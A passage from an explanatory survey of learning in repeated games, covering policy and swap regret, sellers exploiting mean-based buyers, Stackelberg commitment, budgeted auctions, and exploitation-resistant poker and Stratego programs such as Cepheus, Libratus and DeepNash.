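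Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can meet the standard of repeated policy regret without restrictions on both the comparison strategy and the opponent. If the comparison strategy can change freely from round to round, it can be chosen in hindsight to win every round of a coin-guessing game, while a learner facing an unpredictable coin wins half of them. The same happens if the comparison strategy can depend on the whole history, because it can count the past rounds to find its place in a fixed list of guesses.

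Limiting how many rounds the opponent remembers is not enough to protect the learner, because the opponent can store information in its own moves. A grim-trigger partner that remembers only the last round can keep punishing the learner forever by playing safe whenever it played safe the round before. Liu and colleagues use a similar strategy in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent cooperates or defects in round 2 depending on the learner's first move, then repeats its own previous move in every later round. It is set up in advance to reward whichever first move the learner is less likely to make. As a result, the learner loses at least 0.125 points a round on average, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The block method of Arora and colleagues avoids this problem only because it assumes that the payoffs depend on nothing but the learner's recent moves.

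Liu and colleagues therefore require the opponent's memory to fade, so that the effect of a past event on the probability of the opponent's next move shrinks exponentially over time. Tit-for-tat itself fails this condition, since one move by the learner can change its chance of cooperating from 1 to 0.

One of the three algorithms needs an especially strict version of the condition. With two players, the probability of any move may not vary by more than a factor of 8/7 across histories. A softened tit-for-tat could then cooperate 53% of the time after the learner cooperates and 47% after it defects. By cooperating with this opponent, the learner loses at least 0.2 points immediately and gains at most about 0.05 in the next round, so defecting is always better. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover any opponent that would make cooperation worthwhile in this prisoner's dilemma.

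Another of the algorithms is more promising for such cases. It allows opponents that remember a fixed number of rounds, provided that they play every action with at least some small probability, as tit-for-tat with occasional random mistakes does. The mistakes also keep the opponent from holding a grudge forever, because a partner who plays safe out of habit will eventually play something else. However, the algorithm requires that any changes in the opponent's strategy be slow. The remaining algorithm allows faster changes but relies on a subroutine for an optimisation problem that may be too hard to solve in practice.

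Liu and colleagues also simulated a stag hunt, where two players each earn 1 point if they hunt a stag together and 0.5 if they both hunt hares. Learners that minimised a simplified version of the new regret settled on the stag more often. But both players ran the same algorithm, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it would perform against an unfamiliar opponent.

### Hidden states and hidden moves

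A driver can't see what other drivers intend, and a network defender sees only traces of an attacker. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies learners who see only part of the state. The paper proves that policy regret of order √T is still possible if three conditions hold:

- The learner's observations over a short window reveal enough about the hidden state.
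- The opponent's memory is limited or fades.
- The opponent's replies change smoothly with the learner's policy.

The algorithm picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still compatible with the data, and keeps it for many episodes. After each change of policy, it discards some episodes while the opponent adjusts. For a million episodes and an opponent whose memory of old policies fades by 10% per episode, it discards 145 each time. It also drops a policy early if new data contradict the model behind it. Without this check, one badly informed choice could last for a constant fraction of the match.

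"Minimax-optimal" refers to how regret grows with the number of episodes, T, and with a measure of the game's complexity. The matching lower bound comes from a game in which the opponent does nothing and the learner has to find the one route with a slightly higher reward than the others. The need for ordinary trial and error is therefore enough to rule out regret that grows more slowly than √T. Planning with hidden states is also extremely hard computationally, even when the learner knows the rules of the game. The smoothness condition depends only on how the learner appears to behave at the current step, so the burglar who thinks ahead fails to meet it too.

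The value of the game is a less ambitious benchmark that needs no assumptions about how the opponent reacts. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a learner that can't see the opponent's moves. The opponent may remember everything and know the learner's algorithm, but not its random draws. In this setting, the learner can't guarantee low external regret unless the number of episodes is exponential in their length. With 20 steps per episode, the lower bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes for roughly the first million. But earlier work had shown that a learner can keep its shortfall from the game's value to order K^(2/3) over K episodes.

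The new paper compares the learner's results with the value of a game in which the opponent can use only the policies it actually used, instead of the value of the full game. This benchmark is harder to meet when the opponent is less varied. If the opponent never changes policy, the algorithm's shortfall is its external regret, which is of order √K over K episodes. Over a million episodes, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. If the opponent changes policy L times, the shortfall is at most of order √(LK), and the learner doesn't need to know L in advance.

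The drawback of dropping the assumptions is that the value can be far below what the learner could have earned. In Loftin and Oliehoek's game, tossing a coin every round guarantees an average of 1 point whatever the partner does, and no strategy guarantees more. The learner that guessed wrong earned 999 points in 1,000 rounds, so it almost met this standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed amount is 0.2 points a round, a third of what two cooperating players get.

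### Opponents that are learning too

Against tit-for-tat, a player can't keep both kinds of regret low. It has to cooperate almost always to keep policy regret low and defect almost always to keep external regret low, and either choice leaves about 0.4 a round of the other regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states a general theorem that such conflicts exist. In its example, the learner gets ½ for repeating an action a third time, 1 for changing after two equal moves, and 0 whenever its previous two moves differed. As described, the example doesn't quite work, because a learner that changes action every second round averages ½ and has no regret of either kind, which is impossible against tit-for-tat.

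Their main point is that the conflict disappears when the opponent is learning to serve its own interests rather than trying to make the learner look bad. They prove that if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves it saw would barely change its play. For exponential weights, changing the last m moves shifts the algorithm's move probabilities by a total of order m√T over T rounds. With m = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 0.01 a round. If the opponent hardly reacts to recent moves, the learner would have earned about the same by playing differently whether the opponent kept its original moves or reacted to the change.

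The theorem doesn't cover every self-interested opponent. Tit-for-tat is part of an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a self-interested player can reasonably use it, but the theorem excludes it because it isn't a no-regret algorithm. The theorem also uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the learner's last m moves instead of the whole history. An opponent using exponential weights reacts slowly, but its reactions add up. With the step size of 0.0083 from the matching pennies example, ten identical moves by the learner can raise the opponent's probability of choosing the better reply from 50% to 52%, while 1,000 can raise it to over 99.9%. A ten-move window therefore misses most of what a patient learner could gain or lose by influencing such an opponent.

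### Which assumptions fit a human or AI rival

Limited memory is plausible for people in long matches, who forget most individual moves. But they may remember one that they took as a betrayal, and a program with a log can keep everything. A learner can't confirm a memory limit by watching, because a rival that has behaved normally for 1,000 rounds may still react to the first. Permanent punishment can also be sensible. A marketplace that bans a seller for life after one fraud is using a grim trigger, and the threat is useful even if the marketplace later loses some business because of the ban. Loftin and Oliehoek raise the option of answering the impossibility results by assuming that partners adapt only in rational ways, but this assumption helps less if rational partners may also punish forever.

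A fixed rule of reply describes a program fairly well between updates. The √(LK) guarantee fits well if the program's owners release a few new versions during a long contest. It doesn't fit a person who is still improving or a program that trains after every match, since either could change policy in every episode.

The assumption that an opponent's replies change smoothly with the learner's policy becomes less realistic as the opponent gets better at identifying and exploiting that policy. In matching pennies, a perfect opponent switches from always playing heads to always playing tails when the learner's probability of heads crosses one half, and no smoothness condition allows such a jump. Opponents come closer to satisfying the condition when they are uncertain about the learner's policy or randomise between replies of similar value.

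The worst results in the proofs depend on the learner having only one chance at its first move. If developers can run a copy of a software rival, they can avoid this limit by restarting the copy with a blank memory and testing another opening. Two short trials would show which action either of the grim-trigger partners requires. This works only if the copy matches the rival that the learner will meet. Against a person, or a program that runs only on someone else's computers, the first move of the real match may be the only test available.

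## Selling to a buyer that learns

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who knows a no-regret learner's algorithm can win only a little more than the value of the game. A sale is different because both sides can gain from it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proved that a seller who knows the buyer uses a standard no-regret algorithm can take almost all of that gain.

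They consider a seller who offers one buyer one item in each round. The item's value to the buyer varies at random, and only the buyer knows that value. In their main example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, the items are worth 600 points to the buyer on average. A seller who charges the same price throughout can expect at most 300 points, which is what they would get by charging 1/4 and selling every item, 1/2 and selling half of them, or 1 and selling a quarter.

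### Free items first, high prices later

The seller's method works on mean-based algorithms, which favour the action with the highest total payoff so far. An algorithm is γ-mean-based over T rounds if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff is more than γT below another's. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights, EXP3 and follow the perturbed leader are all mean-based.

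Suppose the buyer keeps a separate record for each possible value of the item and chooses whether to buy. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 afterwards. Each row of the table treats every round as if the item had the value in the first column.

| Value to the buyer | Gain from 600 free items | Loss on each later purchase | Gain runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | 3/4 | After round 800 |
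| 1/2 | 300 | 1/2 | After round 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |

The buyer keeps paying 1 for items worth 1/2 because buying still has a higher total than not buying. The seller sells all 200 items in rounds 601 to 800 and half of the last 400. The seller therefore earns 400 points, a third more than any fixed price would earn.

The buyer's external regret is nevertheless zero. When the item was worth 1/2, buying every time earned 0 overall, the same as never buying. Stopping at round 600 would have earned much more, but external regret compares the buyer's earnings only with those from taking the same action every time.

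The seller can offer more bids, each with its own free and expensive periods, so that the buyer buys in every round and finishes with almost no net gain. Revenue then approaches the full 600 points. The seller can fix this schedule before the first round and needs to know only how the buyer learns, not how likely each value is.

A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth is safer, but the seller can still earn more than with a fixed price. Suppose winners pay their bids, and the minimum bid falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after 400 rounds. When the item is worth 1, a mean-based buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because a bid of 1/4 won nothing in the first 400 rounds and its total gain only catches up in round 1,200. The seller earns 350 points, the maximum under Braverman and colleagues' formula for this kind of buyer, apart from terms that become negligible in long games.

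Braverman and colleagues argue that the buyer's behavior looks foolish only to someone who knows the schedule, since the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly.

### Committing to a fixed strategy

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first, when the other player then best-responds. For the seller above, it is 1/4 of a point a round, the revenue from the best fixed price. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis to all two-player games with finitely many actions. They proved that an opponent can earn almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner by playing the same mixed strategy throughout, because the learner eventually settles on the best response. The opponent may first need to adjust the strategy slightly so that the learner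 has only one best response. The proof also assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action.

This guarantee applies to an opponent facing a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the opponent earns less than its Stackelberg value.

The opponent can't earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions, but it sometimes can if the learner has three. The next table adapts an example from Deng and colleagues, who use a smaller positive number in place of 0.1. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

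| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 points a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Right and exactly 0 against Left. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

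Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, let the learner always play the action with the highest total so far. These are the totals that each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for 550 rounds and Right for the other 450. Mid is the best reply throughout the second half, but its total is so low after the first half that it catches up only at the very end. The opponent earns 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in all, and would earn ten times as much in a game ten times as long. The learner finishes with 0 points, and no single action played throughout would have scored more.

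### Why low swap regret prevents this

Swap regret is the most a learner could have gained by picking one replacement for each action and using it in every round where it played that action. In the example, the learner would have gained 450 points by playing Mid in the 450 rounds where it played Right. Its swap regret is therefore 450, although its external regret is 0.

In this game, the opponent's total profit is at most twice the learner's swap regret. The opponent earns points only when the learner plays Right. Suppose this happens in N rounds, and the opponent plays Bottom in a fraction q of them. The opponent earns N(4q − 2) points in those rounds, which is twice the N(2q − 1) the learner would have earned by playing Mid instead. So if swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the opponent can't keep its average above the Stackelberg value of 0.

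Deng and colleagues prove the general result in a similar way. They group the rounds by the learner's action. If swap regret is low, the action in each group was close to a best response to the opponent's mix of moves in that group. An opponent who had committed to that mix would have earned at most the Stackelberg value, so the actual opponent can't have earned much more. How much more depends on the game. Hartline gives an example where a swap regret of only 0.001 a round would allow the opponent an extra 0.1 a round.

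Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, then in some game an opponent can earn R/2 points more than the Stackelberg value would give it over the same number of rounds. An algorithm that doesn't control swap regret is therefore open to manipulation in some game.

A learner that reacts quickly to changes can still be exploited. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a learner that has low external regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole game. In a game where each player has three actions, an opponent who keeps switching at the right moments still averages 1/2 per round against this learner, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

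### Building a low-swap-regret learner

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. As Hartline explains it, a learner with k actions does the following:

1. Run k copies of the original algorithm, one for each action. In every round, each copy recommends a mix of actions.
2. Find a set of probabilities that reproduces itself: picking a copy with these probabilities and then following its recommendation leads to each action with the same probability as its copy.
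3. Draw an action with these probabilities.
4. Show each copy the round's payoffs, multiplied by the probability of that copy's action.

The copy for Right in effect handles the rounds in which the learner plays Right. Its external regret measures how much more the learner could have gained by playing something else in those rounds, and the sum of the copies' regrets bounds swap regret. In the game above, the copy for Right has hardly any data when the learner first switches to Right, so the 500 rounds in which Mid did badly have little effect on it, and it soon recommends Mid.

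The protection takes longer to become effective. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the best version that Hartline mentions has an average swap regret of at most 2√(k ln k / n) after n rounds, compared with 2√(ln k / n) for external regret. The learner therefore needs k times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With 100 actions, lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 7,400 rounds for external regret and 740,000 for swap regret.

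### Buyers with private information

Low swap regret for each value of the item would not have protected the buyer in the first example. The buyer had only two actions, so low external regret implied low swap regret, yet the seller earned 400 points instead of 300. Mansour and colleagues show that this problem is general in Bayesian games, where the learner has private information such as the item's value.

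They solve this by treating a complete plan, which says what to do for every value, as a single action. After round 800, the buyer's plan was to buy whenever the item was worth at least 1/2. Replacing it with a plan to buy only when the item was worth 1 would have saved half a point in a quarter of the last 400 rounds, or 50 points in total. This regret doesn't show up in the separate record for items worth 1/2, because the buyer bought in every round and the early free items offset the later losses.

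Mansour and colleagues call the corresponding measure polytope swap regret, and they prove that keeping it low prevents the opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value. But the running time and regret bound of their general algorithm both grow with the number of plans, and a buyer with ten possible bids and ten possible values has ten billion plans.

Methods that need less computation work for particular kinds of sale. Braverman and colleagues have the buyer also consider acting as if the item were worth less than it is, so the seller earns no more than the best fixed price would bring. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) achieves similar protection in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. It uses online gradient ascent, which makes a small correction after each round and needs only a constant amount of memory.

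### What the cap does not promise

Limiting the seller's revenue does not guarantee the buyer a profit. Fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn the seller 300 points, but they leave the buyer with 300, 150 and 0 respectively. A seller who can't manipulate the buyer has no reason to prefer the lower prices. The buyer who fell for the free items kept 150 points because it got some items worth 1 for nothing, so it did better than a well-protected buyer who faces a fixed price of 1.

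The three-action game is similar. The manipulated learner scored 0 in total. If the opponent instead commits to playing Top and Bottom almost equally often, the learner's best response is Right, which also earns it 0. Low swap regret prevents the opponent from winning 900 points, but it doesn't necessarily gain the learner any.

A learner might do better by committing to a strategy of its own. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, studied two players who both use no-swap-regret algorithms. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player could gain a significant amount per round by switching to its own Stackelberg strategy. The paper also describes games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret learner never does worse, and sometimes does better, with low external regret than with low swap regret, even though low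 swap regret is the stronger guarantee.

### How hard a learner is to exploit

An opponent who wants to earn as much as possible has to plan the whole sequence of moves, because each move affects the learner's later behaviour. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a sequence that comes within some fixed amount per round of the best one when the learner uses exponential weights. They show that a fast planning method would also give good solutions to a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

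*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to opponents who may randomise. In the paper's game, the opponent spends some rounds preparing an option and later rounds collecting the reward from it. The learner has "alarm" actions that limit the reward if the opponent prepares two incompatible options. Planning well therefore requires finding a large set of compatible options, which is a well-known hard problem. Planning well is easy in zero-sum games, because an opponent who always plays the best reply to the learner's current mix of actions earns the best possible total to within the learner's regret bound.

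These results give a learner little protection, because they concern the best plan in specially built games with many actions, and a much simpler plan may still be very profitable. The seller's schedule of free and expensive items, for example, takes almost no computation. Assos and colleagues also cite an efficient method for exploiting a learner that uses exponential weights when each player has only two actions.

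Not knowing the learner's payoffs can be a bigger obstacle. An opponent that knows them can find its Stackelberg strategy by solving a few linear programs. Otherwise, it has to try out strategies and watch the replies. Brown and colleagues describe a class of games in which the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions against some mean-based learners, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner, even though no-swap-regret learners are harder to manipulate. A mean-based learner's reply to a new strategy can be misleading for a long time because it still depends on all the earlier rounds.

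*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an imperfect model of the learner would help its opponent. With a good simulator, the opponent needs a polynomial rather than exponential number of rounds, including practice rounds against the simulator, to earn close to its Stackelberg value, minus a loss due to the simulator's error.

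A small error in predicting the learner's payoffs can cause the opponent large losses. In a two-action example from the paper, the opponent's best commitment is to play its first action two thirds of the time, which earns 1/3 of a point a round. With a slightly wrong prediction, the opponent would play it 70% of the time and still earn 0.3. An error of the same size in the other direction would make the learner switch to its other action, and the opponent would lose about 3.7 points a round.

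When there are two actions, the opponent can check the advice by trying mixes on either side of the suggested one to see whether the learner's reply changes. In larger games, checking can take as long as finding the strategy without advice. Handina and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee both earnings close to the Stackelberg value when the advice is accurate and low regret when it is not. An opponent that knows how quickly the learner adapts can get a weaker guarantee. It does at least as well as in some outcome of ordinary no-regret play, and better in some cases where the advice is good.

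### Budgets connect the rounds

Advertisers usually have a budget, so money spent now is not available later. This makes low external regret impossible to guarantee. Suppose a buyer can afford 500 items over 1,000 rounds. Each item is worth 1 point in the first half and either 0 or 2 points in the second. If the buyer buys x items in the first half, it ends up at least 500 − x points short of the best total when the later items are worth 0, and at least x points short when the later items are worth 2. Whatever x is, one of these shortfalls is at least 250.

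A budget also changes what an opponent can gain by committing to a strategy. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study a learner bidding against a rival that has its own budget. The rival can sometimes earn more by spending heavily in one phase and sparingly in another than by using any single strategy throughout. The paper therefore replaces the Stackelberg value with a budgeted version that allows two phases.

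Under a rule much like those that large advertising platforms use, the learner bids a multiple of the item's value, raising the multiple after it underspends and lowering it after it overspends. The rule is deterministic, so a rival who knows it can predict every bid. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the rival still can't earn more than the budgeted Stackelberg value plus an amount of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. The proof requires that the learner's values, when they aren't zero, are never tiny compared with the rival's. Without this condition, a rival can profit from the periods when the multiple is still adjusting, and its gain can grow almost in proportion to T.

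Outside auctions, no deterministic rule is safe in every game, as matching pennies shows. For general games with budgets, Fikioris and colleagues designed a randomised learner that forecasts its own payoffs and costs and chooses the best response its budget allows. The opponent's extra gain is at most of order √T. The learner also has low regret whenever the opponent plays a fixed mixed strategy for a long stretch, a more modest goal than low regret against every sequence.

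### Evidence from advertising auctions

Researchers studying real bidders have mostly asked whether they behave like no-regret learners. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) developed a way to estimate what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming the advertiser has low regret, and applied it to data from Microsoft's search advertising. Braverman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the behavior of most bidders on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is consistent with no-regret learning.

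The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers don't know what a click is worth to each advertiser. They often choose the value that minimizes the advertiser's regret, which makes low regret easier to find. We also can't conclude from the data that bidders use the mean-based algorithms that a seller could exploit, because a bidder who reasons perfectly about each auction would have low regret too.

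*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested the estimation method in an experiment with 120 bidders, and *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) used the no-regret assumption to predict future bids. Hartline reports that such methods have predicted behaviour better than classical models in experiments with people and in advertising auctions where the supply changed.

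None of these studies tests whether a seller manipulated the bidders' learning. Braverman and colleagues mention only anecdotal evidence that search engines change their minimum prices over time when an advertisement has a single bidder, and a seller might do that for many other reasons. Their method of full extraction also covers only one buyer. With several buyers, a seller that gave items away carelessly would often give them to buyers who value them less, which would reduce the total value it could extract. But Hartline notes that many online marketplaces supply bidding and pricing algorithms to their own participants, so a seller may well know how its buyers learn.

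## Poker and Stratego programs built to resist exploitation

A seller can manipulate a learning buyer because both sides gain from a sale. In two-player poker, every chip one player wins comes from the other, so von Neumann's guarantee applies to anyone who plays an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats. Such a strategy is hard to find in a game with trillions of possible situations.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

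The two-player version of Kuhn poker is small enough to follow by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card from a three-card deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player bets another chip or passes. After a pass, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call by adding a chip, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

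Players know only their own card and the betting so far. A first player with the jack can't tell whether the opponent has the queen or the king. Situations that look the same to the player who has to act form an information set. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each player.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a small no-regret learner at every information set. The program plays both seats and repeats four steps:

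1. At each information set, work out what each action would earn if both players then followed their current strategies.
2. Subtract what the current mix of actions earns. The difference is the action's regret for this round.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this information set, and add the result to the action's running total.
4. In the next round, play the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

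Step 3 is the "counterfactual" part. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the program keeps learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

The table follows a first player who holds a jack. Both players start by choosing each action half the time. The multiplier in step 3 never changes for this information set, so the table omits it.

| Round | Chance of betting | Betting earns | Passing earns | Total regret for betting | Total regret for passing |
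|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

In round 1 the second player folds to half of all bets, so bluffing with the jack loses less than passing. From round 2 the second player calls with a queen or king, and every bluff loses two chips. By round 4 the first player has stopped bluffing. Once bluffs are rare, the second player does better by folding queens, which eventually makes bluffing profitable again.

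The current strategies can keep cycling like this, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, so CFR outputs each player's average strategy instead. The regret of a whole strategy is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. If those regrets are all small, the total is small too, which makes the average strategies hard to exploit in a two-player zero-sum game. CFR also needs far less memory than a learner that treats every complete strategy as one action. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with 288 information sets but over 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies.

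*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the equilibria of Kuhn poker. In these, the first player bluffs with a jack at most a third of the time and bets with a king three times as often. The second player calls a bet with a queen a third of the time and, after a pass, bluffs with a jack a third of the time. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

To measure a strategy's exploitability, a program finds the best response by working backwards from the end of the game. At each information set, it picks the action that earns the most on average, given the strategy's known probabilities. Suppose a cautious second player bets or calls only with a king. The best response bluffs with every jack and never calls with a queen. It wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, whereas the first player would lose 1/18 if both played equilibrium strategies, so the cautious strategy's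 exploitability is 2/9 of a chip.

### Cepheus

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.4 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. Bowling's team announced in 2015 that it had essentially solved the game with a program called Cepheus. The program used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that did badly early on can be chosen again as soon as it starts to do well. Ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes of storage, and compression reduced this to under 11.

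Bowling and colleagues set their target for Cepheus's exploitability by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always using the best response to Cepheus. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). If Cepheus's exploitability were a thousandth of a big blind per hand, this perfect opponent would still have about one chance in 20 of being behind after 61 million hands. Cepheus's actual exploitability is lower than that.

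This is the strongest guarantee for any of the poker programs, because the calculation covers every possible opponent instead of a sample. Winning matches is much weaker evidence that a program resists exploitation. Polaris beat professionals at the same game in 2008, but according to slides from Swarthmore College, its exploitability was roughly a quarter of a big bet per game, hundreds of times the limit that Cepheus met.

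### Testing no-limit programs with local best response

No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size up to a player's whole stack, which can give the game over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Programs of the mid-2010s solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. The best of them were closely matched. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

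Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to test such programs that takes little computation and doesn't require a full best response. Their method, local best response, has access to the program's strategy. It starts by treating all of the program's possible two-card hands as equally likely. After each action by the program, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand. It then chooses its own action as if the program might fold in reply but there would be no further betting.

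Local best response is a legal way to play poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response. Its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability, sometimes a loose one. For example, when both players have 200 big blinds, the best response to someone who always calls is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything with the better half of hands, which wins 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as it is ahead and wins only 34 per hand.

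Even so, it won more than 3 big blinds per hand from programs that grouped similar hands, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The grouping caused more of the losses than the limited bet sizes did, because an opponent who plays the exact cards can profit from every distinction the program ignores. These losses had not shown up in tournaments, probably because the leading programs used similar simplifications and none was built to attack another.

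Lisý and Bowling's results show that these programs were not close to equilibrium. The results don't predict how much a professional would win, because the attacker had the program's exact probabilities, which a human opponent would have to infer from play. Programs that recomputed their strategy during each hand did better on this test. One of them, DeepStack, beat local best response in 2017.

### How Libratus repaired its strategy overnight

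In January 2017 four professionals played 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. The three-week match gave the players time to look for weaknesses. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that the program won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

Libratus started from a "blueprint", an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game. Later in a hand, it solved the rest in more detail, with constraints meant to leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint. When a player bet an amount that the simplified game didn't include, Libratus added it and solved again.

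The professionals tried unusual bet sizes to find places where the blueprint was inaccurate. Each night a supercomputer computed equilibrium play for some of the bet sizes they had used, favouring those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint, and added the results to the blueprint. The professionals' attacks identified the weakest parts of Libratus's strategy. Libratus didn't model the players to exploit their habits, so they couldn't mislead it by faking a habit.

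Unlike Cepheus's guarantee, these repairs covered only gaps that four people had found, and they required a supercomputer between sessions. A frozen copy of Libratus would have kept any remaining gaps. The match is still unusually good evidence because the players were experts who each had tens of thousands of hands to adapt.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em. In 2019 it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Murgoci and colleagues group Pluribus with the two-player programs as an approximate equilibrium player, but even an exact equilibrium strategy would not have given it the guarantee against losing on average that such a strategy provides in two-player poker.

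Low regret makes average strategies hard to exploit only when one player's earnings are exactly the other's losses. With six players, a loss by one can be a gain for any of the others, so CFR may produce average strategies that aren't an equilibrium. Even in an equilibrium, a single opponent who changed strategy could make Pluribus lose chips to a third player, because the equilibrium ensures only that the opponent wouldn't gain from the change. Two opponents might also share information about their cards, or avoid betting against each other while both attack Pluribus. Even without cheating, the others could follow a different equilibrium from Pluribus, as in the three-player voting game.

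Pluribus is good evidence that self-play and search can beat experts who compete normally. How much it could lose to opponents who cooperate against it remains unknown, since the professionals in the match each played for themselves.

### DeepNash and the size of Stratego

Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy would again be safe. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a hold'em opponent. Nobody can compute an exact best response, and even local best response would fail because it would have to track the probability of every possible arrangement.

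*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned by self-play using the regularised dynamics that make circling strategies spiral in towards equilibrium. The proof of convergence assumes exact updates, but DeepNash approximates them with a neural network, so its closeness to equilibrium has to be tested empirically. DeepMind (2022) noted that a perfectly unexploitable player would win at least 50% of the time against any opponent.

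DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website and reached the site's top three. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this was a weak test of exploitability. Most strong players had left Gravon by then. The remaining opponents didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

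### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000 in computing costs. They estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at the same 2025 prices. Ataraxos also needed about 160 million practice games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them. Both improve by self-play, with a penalty for becoming too predictable. The penalty and the updates start large and shrink together during training, which keeps the strategies from cycling while allowing them to improve. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but lost most of its randomness, which often made it easy to exploit.

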